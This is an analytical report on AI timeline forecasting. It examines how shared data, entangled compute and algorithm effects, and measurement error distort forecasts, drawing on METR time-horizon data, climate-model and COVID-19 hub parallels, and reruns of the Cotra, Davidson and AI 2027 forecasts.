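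A larger change in METR's data had already shifted two forecasters' timelines together. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included METR's new set of tasks, its results for new systems, and their estimates of the doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Both medians moved about a year and a half, while the gap between them stayed at roughly two years. Both forecasts improved if the new measurements are good and got worse if they are misleading, but the gap would look much the same either way.

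The measurements may well contain other errors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's data then contained only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Every forecast that used the 2025 trend depended heavily on those 14 tasks.

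Kokotajlo considers METR's trend the best single source of evidence but is "quite nervous" about relying on it so much. In August 2026 AI Futures Project added forecasting methods based on revenue and on uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work). The group's earlier revenue extrapolation used an Epoch AI dataset, so even this alternative came from a familiar source. But there is little reason for errors in revenue figures to match errors in the lengths of coding tasks, and the effective number of models depends on how correlated their errors are.

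### What a common database gets right

Sharing data also removes disagreements that have nothing to do with how AI works, such as when one modeller defines spending as the cost of training and another defines it as the price of a cluster.

Separate datasets can also make models look more independent without making them more accurate. If the five models with r = 0.6 each have an error variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.68. If each team then collects its own data and adds an unrelated measurement error, also with a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 0.3 and the effective number of models rises from 1.5 to 2.3. But the error variance of the average rises to 0.88, so the forecast is worse. The effective number rises because it compares the average with a single model from the same set, and each of those models has become less accurate.

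Models can also converge because their shared data have improved. The Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040 and moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s only after its inputs were updated. According to AI Futures Project, both compute and algorithms had advanced faster than expected. If so, the model's forecast moved closer to the others because its inputs became more accurate.

Giving every model the same data helps show how much the equations matter. Using the models' agreement as confirmation, or their spread as a margin of error, also requires evidence from outside the shared database. Sharing a chip's published speed is fairly harmless, much like climate models sharing the laws of fluid motion. It is riskier to share estimates, such as the compute of an undisclosed training run or the length of a task nobody has timed, because any error could affect every model.

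A study can serve both purposes by running every model on one dataset and then on another, such as METR's time horizons before and after the correction. The change in results would measure *data uncertainty*, which using a single dataset would hide. It would not reveal an error present in both datasets.

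## Do fitted trends mix inputs and models back together?

METR's correction changed several forecasts at once because modellers had fitted trends to the same measurements. Fitted trends would have another weakness even if every measurement were exact. Compute and algorithms have improved together for years, so the record shows how fast AI has progressed but gives little indication of how much each contributed. A model can therefore match past progress while misjudging those contributions, and then fail once compute stops growing at its usual rate.

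Suppose a system's score on some scale of capability follows

P = a × log C + b × t,

where C is training compute, t is time in years, a is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the yearly gain from everything that improves with time, mainly algorithms. If log C rises by a steady amount c each year, the score rises each year by

a × c + b.

The data reveal this sum but not its parts. A forecaster who thinks compute matters more can raise a, lower b to compensate, and draw exactly the same line through the past. With fivefold growth in compute, c is 0.70 (the logarithm of 5). If the score has been rising by 1.18 a year, all these pairs fit:

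| a | b | Yearly rise with compute growing 5-fold | Yearly rise with compute growing 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Compute doesn't grow that steadily, and its departures from the trend give some information about a. In a regression on n models, the standard error of a is roughly σ / (s√n), where σ is the scatter of the scores around the fitted line and s is the scatter of log compute around its own trend. With 50 models, σ = 0.5 and compute usually within about 25% of its trend (s = 0.1), the standard error is 0.7. An estimate of 1.0 would have a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4, which covers every row of the table.

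### Two models that agree until compute slows

Even if we knew exactly how much compute and algorithms had each improved, we still might not know whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold. In model A, algorithms improve threefold every year regardless of compute. In model B, algorithms improve by a factor of x^0.683 when compute grows by a factor of x. Since 5^0.683 is about 3, both models fit the same past. The table shows the growth in effective compute over the next four years, in orders of magnitude.

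| Yearly growth in compute | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.91 | 6.73 | B about 7 times higher |
| 5-fold | 4.70 | 4.70 | None |
| 2-fold | 3.11 | 2.03 | A 12 times higher |
| None | 1.91 | 0 | A 81 times higher |

In Mira and Tom's crude model, if compute doubles every year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 374 hours (about nine weeks of work) under A, but only 83 hours (two weeks) under B.

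Model uncertainty is zero on the historical path, as it was for the two slowdown rules compared earlier. Adding a scenario with twofold growth produces some, but the variance formulas still attribute 88% of the spread to scenarios and 6% each to models and interaction. Some choices of scenario even make M zero when the models disagree. If the organisers use twofold and 12.5-fold growth, which are equally far from fivefold on a logarithmic scale, each model is 12 times higher than the other in one of the two scenarios. The two models then have the same average, so all their disagreement counts as interaction.

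### Climate models that matched for different reasons

Climate scientists faced the same problem with twentieth-century warming. The warming a model simulates depends on its climate sensitivity and its forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences. Aerosols are fine particles that mostly cool the earth, but nobody knows precisely by how much.

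Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two among climate models, and that the more sensitive models tended to have less forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold. For example, a model that warms by 0.8 °C per unit of forcing and has one unit shows the same 0.8 °C of past warming as a model that warms by 0.4 °C per unit and has two. If forcing later reaches four units in both, the first warms by 3.2 °C in total and the second by 1.6 °C.

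Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, was less worried about such correlations. He argued that we should expect them if the models are conditional on observations, meaning that modellers keep only versions that fit the record. Removing the correlation would not have changed the range of long-term projections much. But he thought the models' agreement with observations might be partly spurious, because most models left out the effect of aerosols on clouds.

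The next generation of models gave different results. *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios* (Forster, Andrews and colleagues, 2013) examined 23 of them. It measured each model's feedbacks from an experiment with no counterpart in history, in which carbon dioxide abruptly quadruples, then worked out the forcing in the model's historical run. It found no significant relationship between sensitivity and forcing, and no sign that modellers had adjusted aerosols to match observed trends. Some models had high forcing and warmed too much. *Why does aerosol forcing control historical global-mean surface temperature change*, a related analysis of 14 models, found a correlation above 0.9 between aerosol forcing and simulated warming.

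*Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (Wang et al., 2021) found another form of compensation in recent models. Models in which clouds amplify warming more also have stronger cooling from aerosols acting on clouds, and the two effects offset each other over the historical period. The paper used a second measurement, the difference in warming between the hemispheres, to tell the models apart. Aerosol pollution was concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere, so strong aerosol cooling should have held back warming there more than in the south. The observed difference fits the models with weaker aerosol effects better.

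AI forecasters can easily run their models on compute paths far from the historical trend, such as one where compute quadruples overnight or one where it stops growing. This would show how much the models disagree on those paths, but not which of them is right, because forecasters can't make the industry follow them.

### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is a detailed attempt to forecast away from the trend, and it uses a version of model B. Its authors, Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of the horizon is

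g_H = e × (1 + r) × g_C,

where g_C is the growth rate of compute, e is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Model B's exponent of 0.683 plays the same part as r.

The forecast doesn't require separate values for e and r. Dividing past growth in the horizon by past growth in compute gives the whole product, and multiplying that by future growth in compute gives the future growth of the horizon. This avoids the identification problem by assuming that compute causes all the progress. If some algorithmic progress would happen without more compute, the product is too large and the forecast slowdown is too severe.

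For future compute, the study uses OpenAI's projections to 2030, in which growth continues at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

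Whitfill and his colleagues also varied their assumptions. Adding a growing number of human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to training compute matter much more, raising the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms are nearly the same across sizes. A single slope between log compute and log time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they corrected for inefficient ratios of data to parameters. This supports a constant e over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the check covers only two families and the trend flattens somewhat at the top of the range. It provides no evidence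 about r, so it doesn't show whether algorithms would keep improving if compute growth slowed.

Training experiments also suggest a link between compute and algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates that scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain by 2023, measured on a log scale. If that is right, slower growth in compute would reduce the gains immediately. It might also delay new discoveries, since an algorithm that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small test. *GATE* acknowledges that effective compute can't represent savings that depend on scale.

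Progress might also speed up while compute slows. AI Futures Project points out that scarcer inputs would bend the time-horizon trend downwards, while AI systems doing research would bend it upwards. Whitfill and his colleagues' main model doesn't include research labour, human or AI, as an input, so it excludes a runaway improvement in software alone. Their forecast therefore holds only if compute for experiments limits research more than labour does.

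### Where the trend begins

A forecaster who ignores compute and extends the trend in time horizon still has to choose which years to fit. METR's January 2026 table gives the doubling time for three starting dates, on both its old and new sets of tasks. The last column uses the doubling times from the new tasks to project forward from a five-hour horizon at the start of 2026.

| Systems released | Old tasks | New tasks | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
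|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | August 2030 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | Early 2029 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | Early 2028 |

Changing the starting year from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time on the new tasks by more than half. Changing the tasks but keeping the starting year cuts it by at most about a fifth. METR measured only 14 systems on the new tasks, so the shortest window has few points, and for the full series it had to reuse the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A later fit on Dror Poleg's website, using METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the full period and 129 since 2023, so the difference between windows still appears after METR's March correction.

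The shorter doubling times are hard to reconcile with the proportional rule, which Whitfill and his colleagues based on the constant growth rates of compute and the time horizon since 2019. If the training compute of leading models kept growing about fivefold a year while the horizon's growth rate more than doubled, something other than training compute must explain the speedup. It could be new training methods, chance, or faster growth in the compute used for experiments, which is less well measured.

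The choice of window can also hide a slowdown. Under the proportional rule, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to 206, close to the 197 days that the long window gives with no slowdown. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow and fits the recent years would therefore predict nearly the same horizon as one who expects no slowdown and fits the full series.

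### When results change the inputs

So far, this report has assumed that compute follows a path chosen in advance. In reality, AI progress also affects investment and research, as some of the forecasting models assume.

In a hypothetical example, investors fund each year's growth in compute in proportion to the previous year's growth in effective compute. For every order of magnitude of growth in effective compute, they pay for 0.59 orders of magnitude more compute. On the historical path, this makes compute grow fivefold every year. Then a chip shortage limits compute growth to twofold for one year.

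| Year | Growth in compute, model A | Growth in compute, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortage) | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2 | 2.9-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 3 | 3.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | 4.1-fold | 2.0-fold |

In model A, algorithms keep improving during the shortage, so investors remain interested and compute growth recovers. In model B, algorithms slow down too, and progress disappoints investors, who never pay for more than another twofold increase. After four years, effective compute differs 66-fold between the two models. A crossed design that held compute growth at twofold in both would show only the twelvefold gap from the earlier example, because under model A compute growth would not stay at twofold.

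Feedback also distorts estimates from past data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of algorithms, and the regression understates algorithmic progress. It overstates progress if developers with better algorithms use less data because they can beat their rivals without as much.

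He measured the effect on artificial results, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues. The true rate of progress in these results was 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume.

There is some evidence of a bias in the real data. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while the regression by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. If the regression underestimates the effect of data, it overestimates the effect of time, and Whitfill's first estimate is that it overstates algorithmic progress about ninefold. Reducing the data part of Ho and colleagues' preferred equation by that much would lower the yearly fall in compute needed from 2.6-fold to about 1.2-fold.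 This correction is very rough, as Whitfill says, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their dataset.

### Ways to separate the two

One remedy is to compare AI models released at about the same time, since their compute varies far more than the trend alone would produce. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, whereas fivefold yearly growth would produce only about a 50-fold difference over the whole period. The regression includes separate effects for three release periods and for each major developer, so the estimated effect of compute doesn't rely on the overall trend.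 Between the first period and the last, algorithmic progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

The detailed results give less support to a steady yearly rate. Nearly all the shared progress came between the first and second periods, and the estimate for the third is no higher than for the second. The estimated effect of compute also depends on which models the sample includes. Among models from major developers, tenfold more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.10 in the half of the sample with less compute and by 0.47 in the half with more. Dividing the time effects by these numbers gives shared progress of about 1.7-fold for the smaller models and 51-fold for the larger ones, with wide margins of error because each half contains only 61 models.

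The compute figures are uncertain too. Mertens and colleagues relied on one website's estimates for large proprietary models and put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run. Leaving out the models with estimates from that website didn't change their finding that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier.

Even with perfect figures, this comparison could not distinguish model A from model B. It measures what one developer gains from using more compute than another at the same date, when both can use the same published research. Both models predict the same gain, but they differ on what would happen to the research if the whole industry had less compute.

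In controlled training experiments, the researcher rather than the developer decides how much compute each run gets. But these experiments use existing algorithms, so they don't show how compute affects the discovery of new ones. Measuring that effect would require giving similar research teams different compute budgets for their experiments and comparing the algorithms they invent.

Whitfill instead suggests looking for an event that changed a developer's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. A chip delivery that arrived a few weeks late might qualify, but a longer delay would also hold up the developer's experiments, and therefore improvements to its algorithms.

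*Held-out periods* help to choose between A and B only if compute growth changed during them, because both models predict the same result for any year of fivefold growth. If growth fell to fourfold for a year, their predictions of effective compute would differ by about 17%. If it fell to twofold, A's prediction would be 1.9 times B's. In Mira and Tom's model, that difference lengthens the time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half its central estimate to more than twice that estimate, so even a severe one-year slowdown might not be enough to distinguish A from B.

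Leaving out individual AI models from the same period is an even weaker test. Ho and colleagues did this with an equation in which algorithms improve only by making scale more useful. The equation predicted the omitted results about as well as equations with no algorithmic progress, and they concluded that gains of this kind had been negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reached almost the opposite conclusion by training models.

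If none of this separates a from b, forecasters can still report which combinations fit. Suppose two pairs of yearly contributions match the past rise of 1.18: 0.70 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms, or 0.90 and 0.28. Drawing each number independently also produces 0.90 with 0.48 and 0.70 with 0.28, which add up to 1.38 and 0.98, neither of which matches the past rise. Over four years of unchanged compute growth, these two extra pairs give forecasts 1.6 points apart on the score, while the two that fit give the same forecast. A *joint distribution* keeps only the pairs that fit, much as Knutti suggested reading climate models as conditional on observations.

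The joint distribution should also cover inputs and models together, so that it pairs model B with lower investment after a disappointing year and model A with a recovery. The results then depend on how much weight each model gets. If both models fit past data equally well, the data can't determine those weights, and the forecaster has to choose them by judgement. Readers can check the effect of that choice only if the forecaster also reports each model's result for each compute path.

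## When a forecast misses, was the input or the model wrong?

Once forecasters know the outcome, they can rerun a model with the actual input values. If the new result is close to the outcome, errors in the original inputs caused the miss. If it is as far off as before, better inputs wouldn't have helped.

Let x̂ stand for the inputs the forecaster assumed, x for the inputs that occurred, f for the model and y for the outcome. Then

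y − f(x̂) = [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [y − f(x)].

The first bracket is the *input error*, the change in the projection when the true inputs replace the assumed ones. The second is the *model error*, the gap that remains. It includes wrong parameters and chance as well as wrong equations.

Mira's model forecasts that the time horizon will grow from five hours at the start of 2026 to 80 hours by the start of 2028. Suppose spending follows Tom's path instead, so effective compute grows only tenfold in those two years, and the horizon turns out to be 12 hours. With the true spending path, Mira's model gives 20 hours. Her input error is therefore −60 hours (20 − 80), and her model error is −8 hours (12 − 20). Her forecast was 6.7 times the actual horizon, with a factor of 4 from the input and 1.7 from the model.

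The two errors can also cancel. If the horizon had reached 80 hours despite the low spending, Mira's forecast would have looked perfect, because a model error of +60 hours would have offset an input error of −60 hours. If several inputs were wrong, she could correct them one at a time to see which mattered most, but the share of the error attributed to each would depend on the order in which she corrected them.

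### The COVID-19 hub

Epidemiologists have the best-documented experience of judging scenarios and models separately. Since December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same scenarios. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds, each with four to nine teams projecting 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios in a two-by-two layout, for example high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less transmissible variant.

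Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked the scenarios before judging the models. The hub had usually chosen its high and low assumptions to bracket the true value. The evaluators had the data to check 19 of the 28 pairs, and 14 of those did bracket it. New variants were a bigger problem. In half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub designed one further round but never released it, because Omicron arrived so soon afterwards.

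To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues dropped every week after an unforeseen variant had reached half of infections. For each remaining week, they kept only the one or two scenarios closest to what happened. This left 292 weeks, 173 of them with two scenarios, and kept 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week.

Even while the scenarios held, the teams were badly overconfident. For weekly cases, the median team's 95% intervals contained the true number only 40% of the time. The hub's combined projection averages the teams' probabilities, so its intervals reflect their disagreements, and these contained the true number 79% of the time. The combined projection was also the best or second-best in 69% of comparisons, and its error score for cases was 46% lower than that of simply assuming cases would stay at their current level. Both the inputs and the models therefore caused large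 errors, because unforeseen variants limited how long the scenarios were useful and the models' intervals were too narrow.

The Delta wave of 2021 is a good example of model error. The scenarios covered values above and below Delta's actual transmissibility, but the projections missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including vaccine protection that waned unexpectedly fast and people changing their behaviour during a quiet early summer. If the scenarios had specified behaviour, that part of the miss would have counted as input error, so the split between input and model error depends on which inputs the organisers specified.

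If the models were well calibrated, the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to what happened should have given the best projections. They did so in only 57% of comparisons. The other comparisons suggest that the hub's projections were sometimes accurate because errors in the scenario and the model cancelled out, as Mira's two errors could.

Howerton and colleagues selected the nearest scenarios without rerunning the models, so some input error remains in their results. They say that rerunning old projections with updated assumptions might be a better way to assess the models. Each team would need to keep a working copy of its old model, which is easier to arrange in advance.

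### Two compute models with corrected inputs

Nobody can yet apply the whole formula to the best-known AI forecasting models, Cotra's and Davidson's, because the dates they project are still in the future and y is unknown. But several years of data on their inputs now exist, so forecasters can correct the inputs and see how far the projections move.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute but ignored the growing length of training runs. Her main error was on algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%, a tripling each year.

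Cotra warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative task that no system can yet do. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, so she should have raised the rate instead.

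A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. It uses Cotra's median date of around 2050 and her growth in price-performance, and assumes that spending doubles every two years. In the simple threshold formula, correcting algorithmic progress only for 2020 to 2025, the years with data, moves the median to about 2045. If threefold progress also continues after 2025, the median moves to about 2035. Only the first five years of this 15-year shift come from a known input error, while the other ten depend on a new forecast. The full model, with its wide spread of compute requirements, would give somewhat different dates.

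The "true" input is itself an estimate. The usual figure for language models is threefold a year, but Whitfill's rough correction for selection bias would cut it to about 1.2-fold, or 20% growth a year, which would make Cotra's 30% slightly too high. That correction is probably too uncertain to vindicate her figure, but it shows that rerunning a model with "what happened" can mean relying on a disputed measurement.

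Astral Codex Ten took many of its numbers from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, for which Crox reran the model. Davidson's figure for growth in effective compute was about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. Crox also lowered the compute requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on his guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks.

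| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With the lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |

The order of correction matters here too, since the growth rates account for about half of the total shift if Crox corrects them first and about 30% if he corrects them second. He also expected growth to slow for lack of money, which brought his average date to 2030.

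He called the change in growth rates uncontroversial and the change in the compute requirement more debatable. The new compute requirement rests on a guess about automation, which he thought could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the change is a recalibration of the model, not an observed input.

Even an apparent error in a growth rate may partly be an error in the model. In Davidson's model, algorithmic progress is an output. Each doubling of research effort yields 1.25 doublings of software performance. To make the model produce threefold progress a year, Crox raised the growth of research effort to 2.4-fold, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Epoch AI had estimated the progress but not the effort. If effort grew 1.8-fold a year, each doubling must have yielded about 1.9 doublings of performance, and part of the apparent input error was a wrong parameter. Crox would have needed a separate measurement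 of research effort to tell an input error from a parameter error.

Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's model, presented his findings to Davidson, and offered five independent arguments for a median later than Davidson's original one. Faster growth in the inputs can't settle a dispute about how the model turns them into automation. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent validation among the field's main weaknesses. They want institutions separate from the AI companies to compare influential models with outcomes as evidence arrives.

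Crox's rerun includes one prediction that people can start to check. In the rerun, overall AI progress barely speeds up in 2026 and 2027 because AI is still doing too little of the research.

### From behind *AI 2027* to ahead of it

Forecasters can check *AI 2027* much sooner, since the scenario gives detailed predictions for each stage. When AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress was about 65% of what had been described. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that this grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The uplift to people's work was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and revenue at the leading companies was 80%. The graders replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Because the grade averages such different quantities, it depends heavily on which ones the graders include.

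The evidence changed in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, relying partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

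METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest forecast from AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

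It was also a clear miss for their own model. Even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. Training compute probably doesn't explain the miss, because the forecast was so recent and METR is confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Other inputs are harder to rule out. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right if the extra money went to experiments and staff.

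Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's parameters and equations but reached no firm conclusion. For their new forecast, they kept the model and its parameter distributions and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures is February 2027. When they also required the futures to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later because the rise since then looked less steep.

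Selecting runs in this way assumes that the miss came from the parameters. If the equations are wrong, the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly. The group's simple extrapolations, which don't use the full model, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. That makes it less likely that the equations alone produced the early date, although most of the extrapolations use the same recent data from Anthropic.

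### Errors in the outcome

All this assumes that METR's estimate is right. If z is the measured outcome and y the true one, the formula needs a third part:

z − f(x̂) = [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [y − f(x)] + [z − y].

The last bracket is *measurement error*. Anyone who leaves it out will blame the model for mistakes in the measurement.

| How Anthropic's acceleration is measured | Pace relative to the past |
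|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Before adding the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The second row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the last two come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7 at an overall pace of 1.9, about 1.3 at a pace of 1.4, and less than 1.1 at a pace of 1.1. At a pace of 1.1, the model would have had little to explain.

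Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say "exactly how much" AI was helping. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked them to reasoning models. But these measures track what AI systems can do, so the finding doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration by helping with research.

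### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in November 2026 that forecasts like these greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. His essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks that their staff give it. He estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

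Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI, at almost nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high by this measure.

Much of that gap could come from what each side measures. METR times skilled people who are often new to the material, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of about threefold at OpenAI, fourfold at Google and at least tenfold for *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* used METR's definition of task length and said that real work might look quite different, so part of the apparent hundredfold error concerns a quantity it didn't forecast.

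Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and even a few such requests can greatly shorten an AI's 80% horizon. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 passes 50% at 12 hours and 80% at a little over one hour. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, the AI would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which on that curve would make its 80% horizon about three times shorter. If 15% were impossible, the horizon would be about 11 times shorter. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad requests and faulty tools, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions, but the exact size of his gap depends on how well he estimated the share of such tasks.

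A constant gap pushes back the forecast date without changing the trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. A growing gap would be evidence of model error, since progress on benchmarks would be carrying over less and less to real work. But the trend predicts only about one doubling in those four months, which is a short period for judging a trend.

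AI Futures Project had already lost some confidence in time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their use of horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows how long a horizon would amount to automated coding. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against the 2025 charts than against the November forecast, which relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic. But that assessment also largely uses tasks with clear answers, so his broader complaint about tidy benchmarks still applies.

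The two sides mainly disagree about which measurement represents AI's ability to do research, and about how much gains on well-defined tasks speed up the whole research process, but they seem to disagree little about how fast compute or spending has grown. They also use data from different companies. Naam wants Anthropic to release success rates by task length, as OpenAI and Google have done. If Anthropic's real-world horizon turned out to be as short as OpenAI's and Google's, even though its research had doubled in speed, then short horizons would be compatible with rapid acceleration, which would resolve much of the apparent contradiction.
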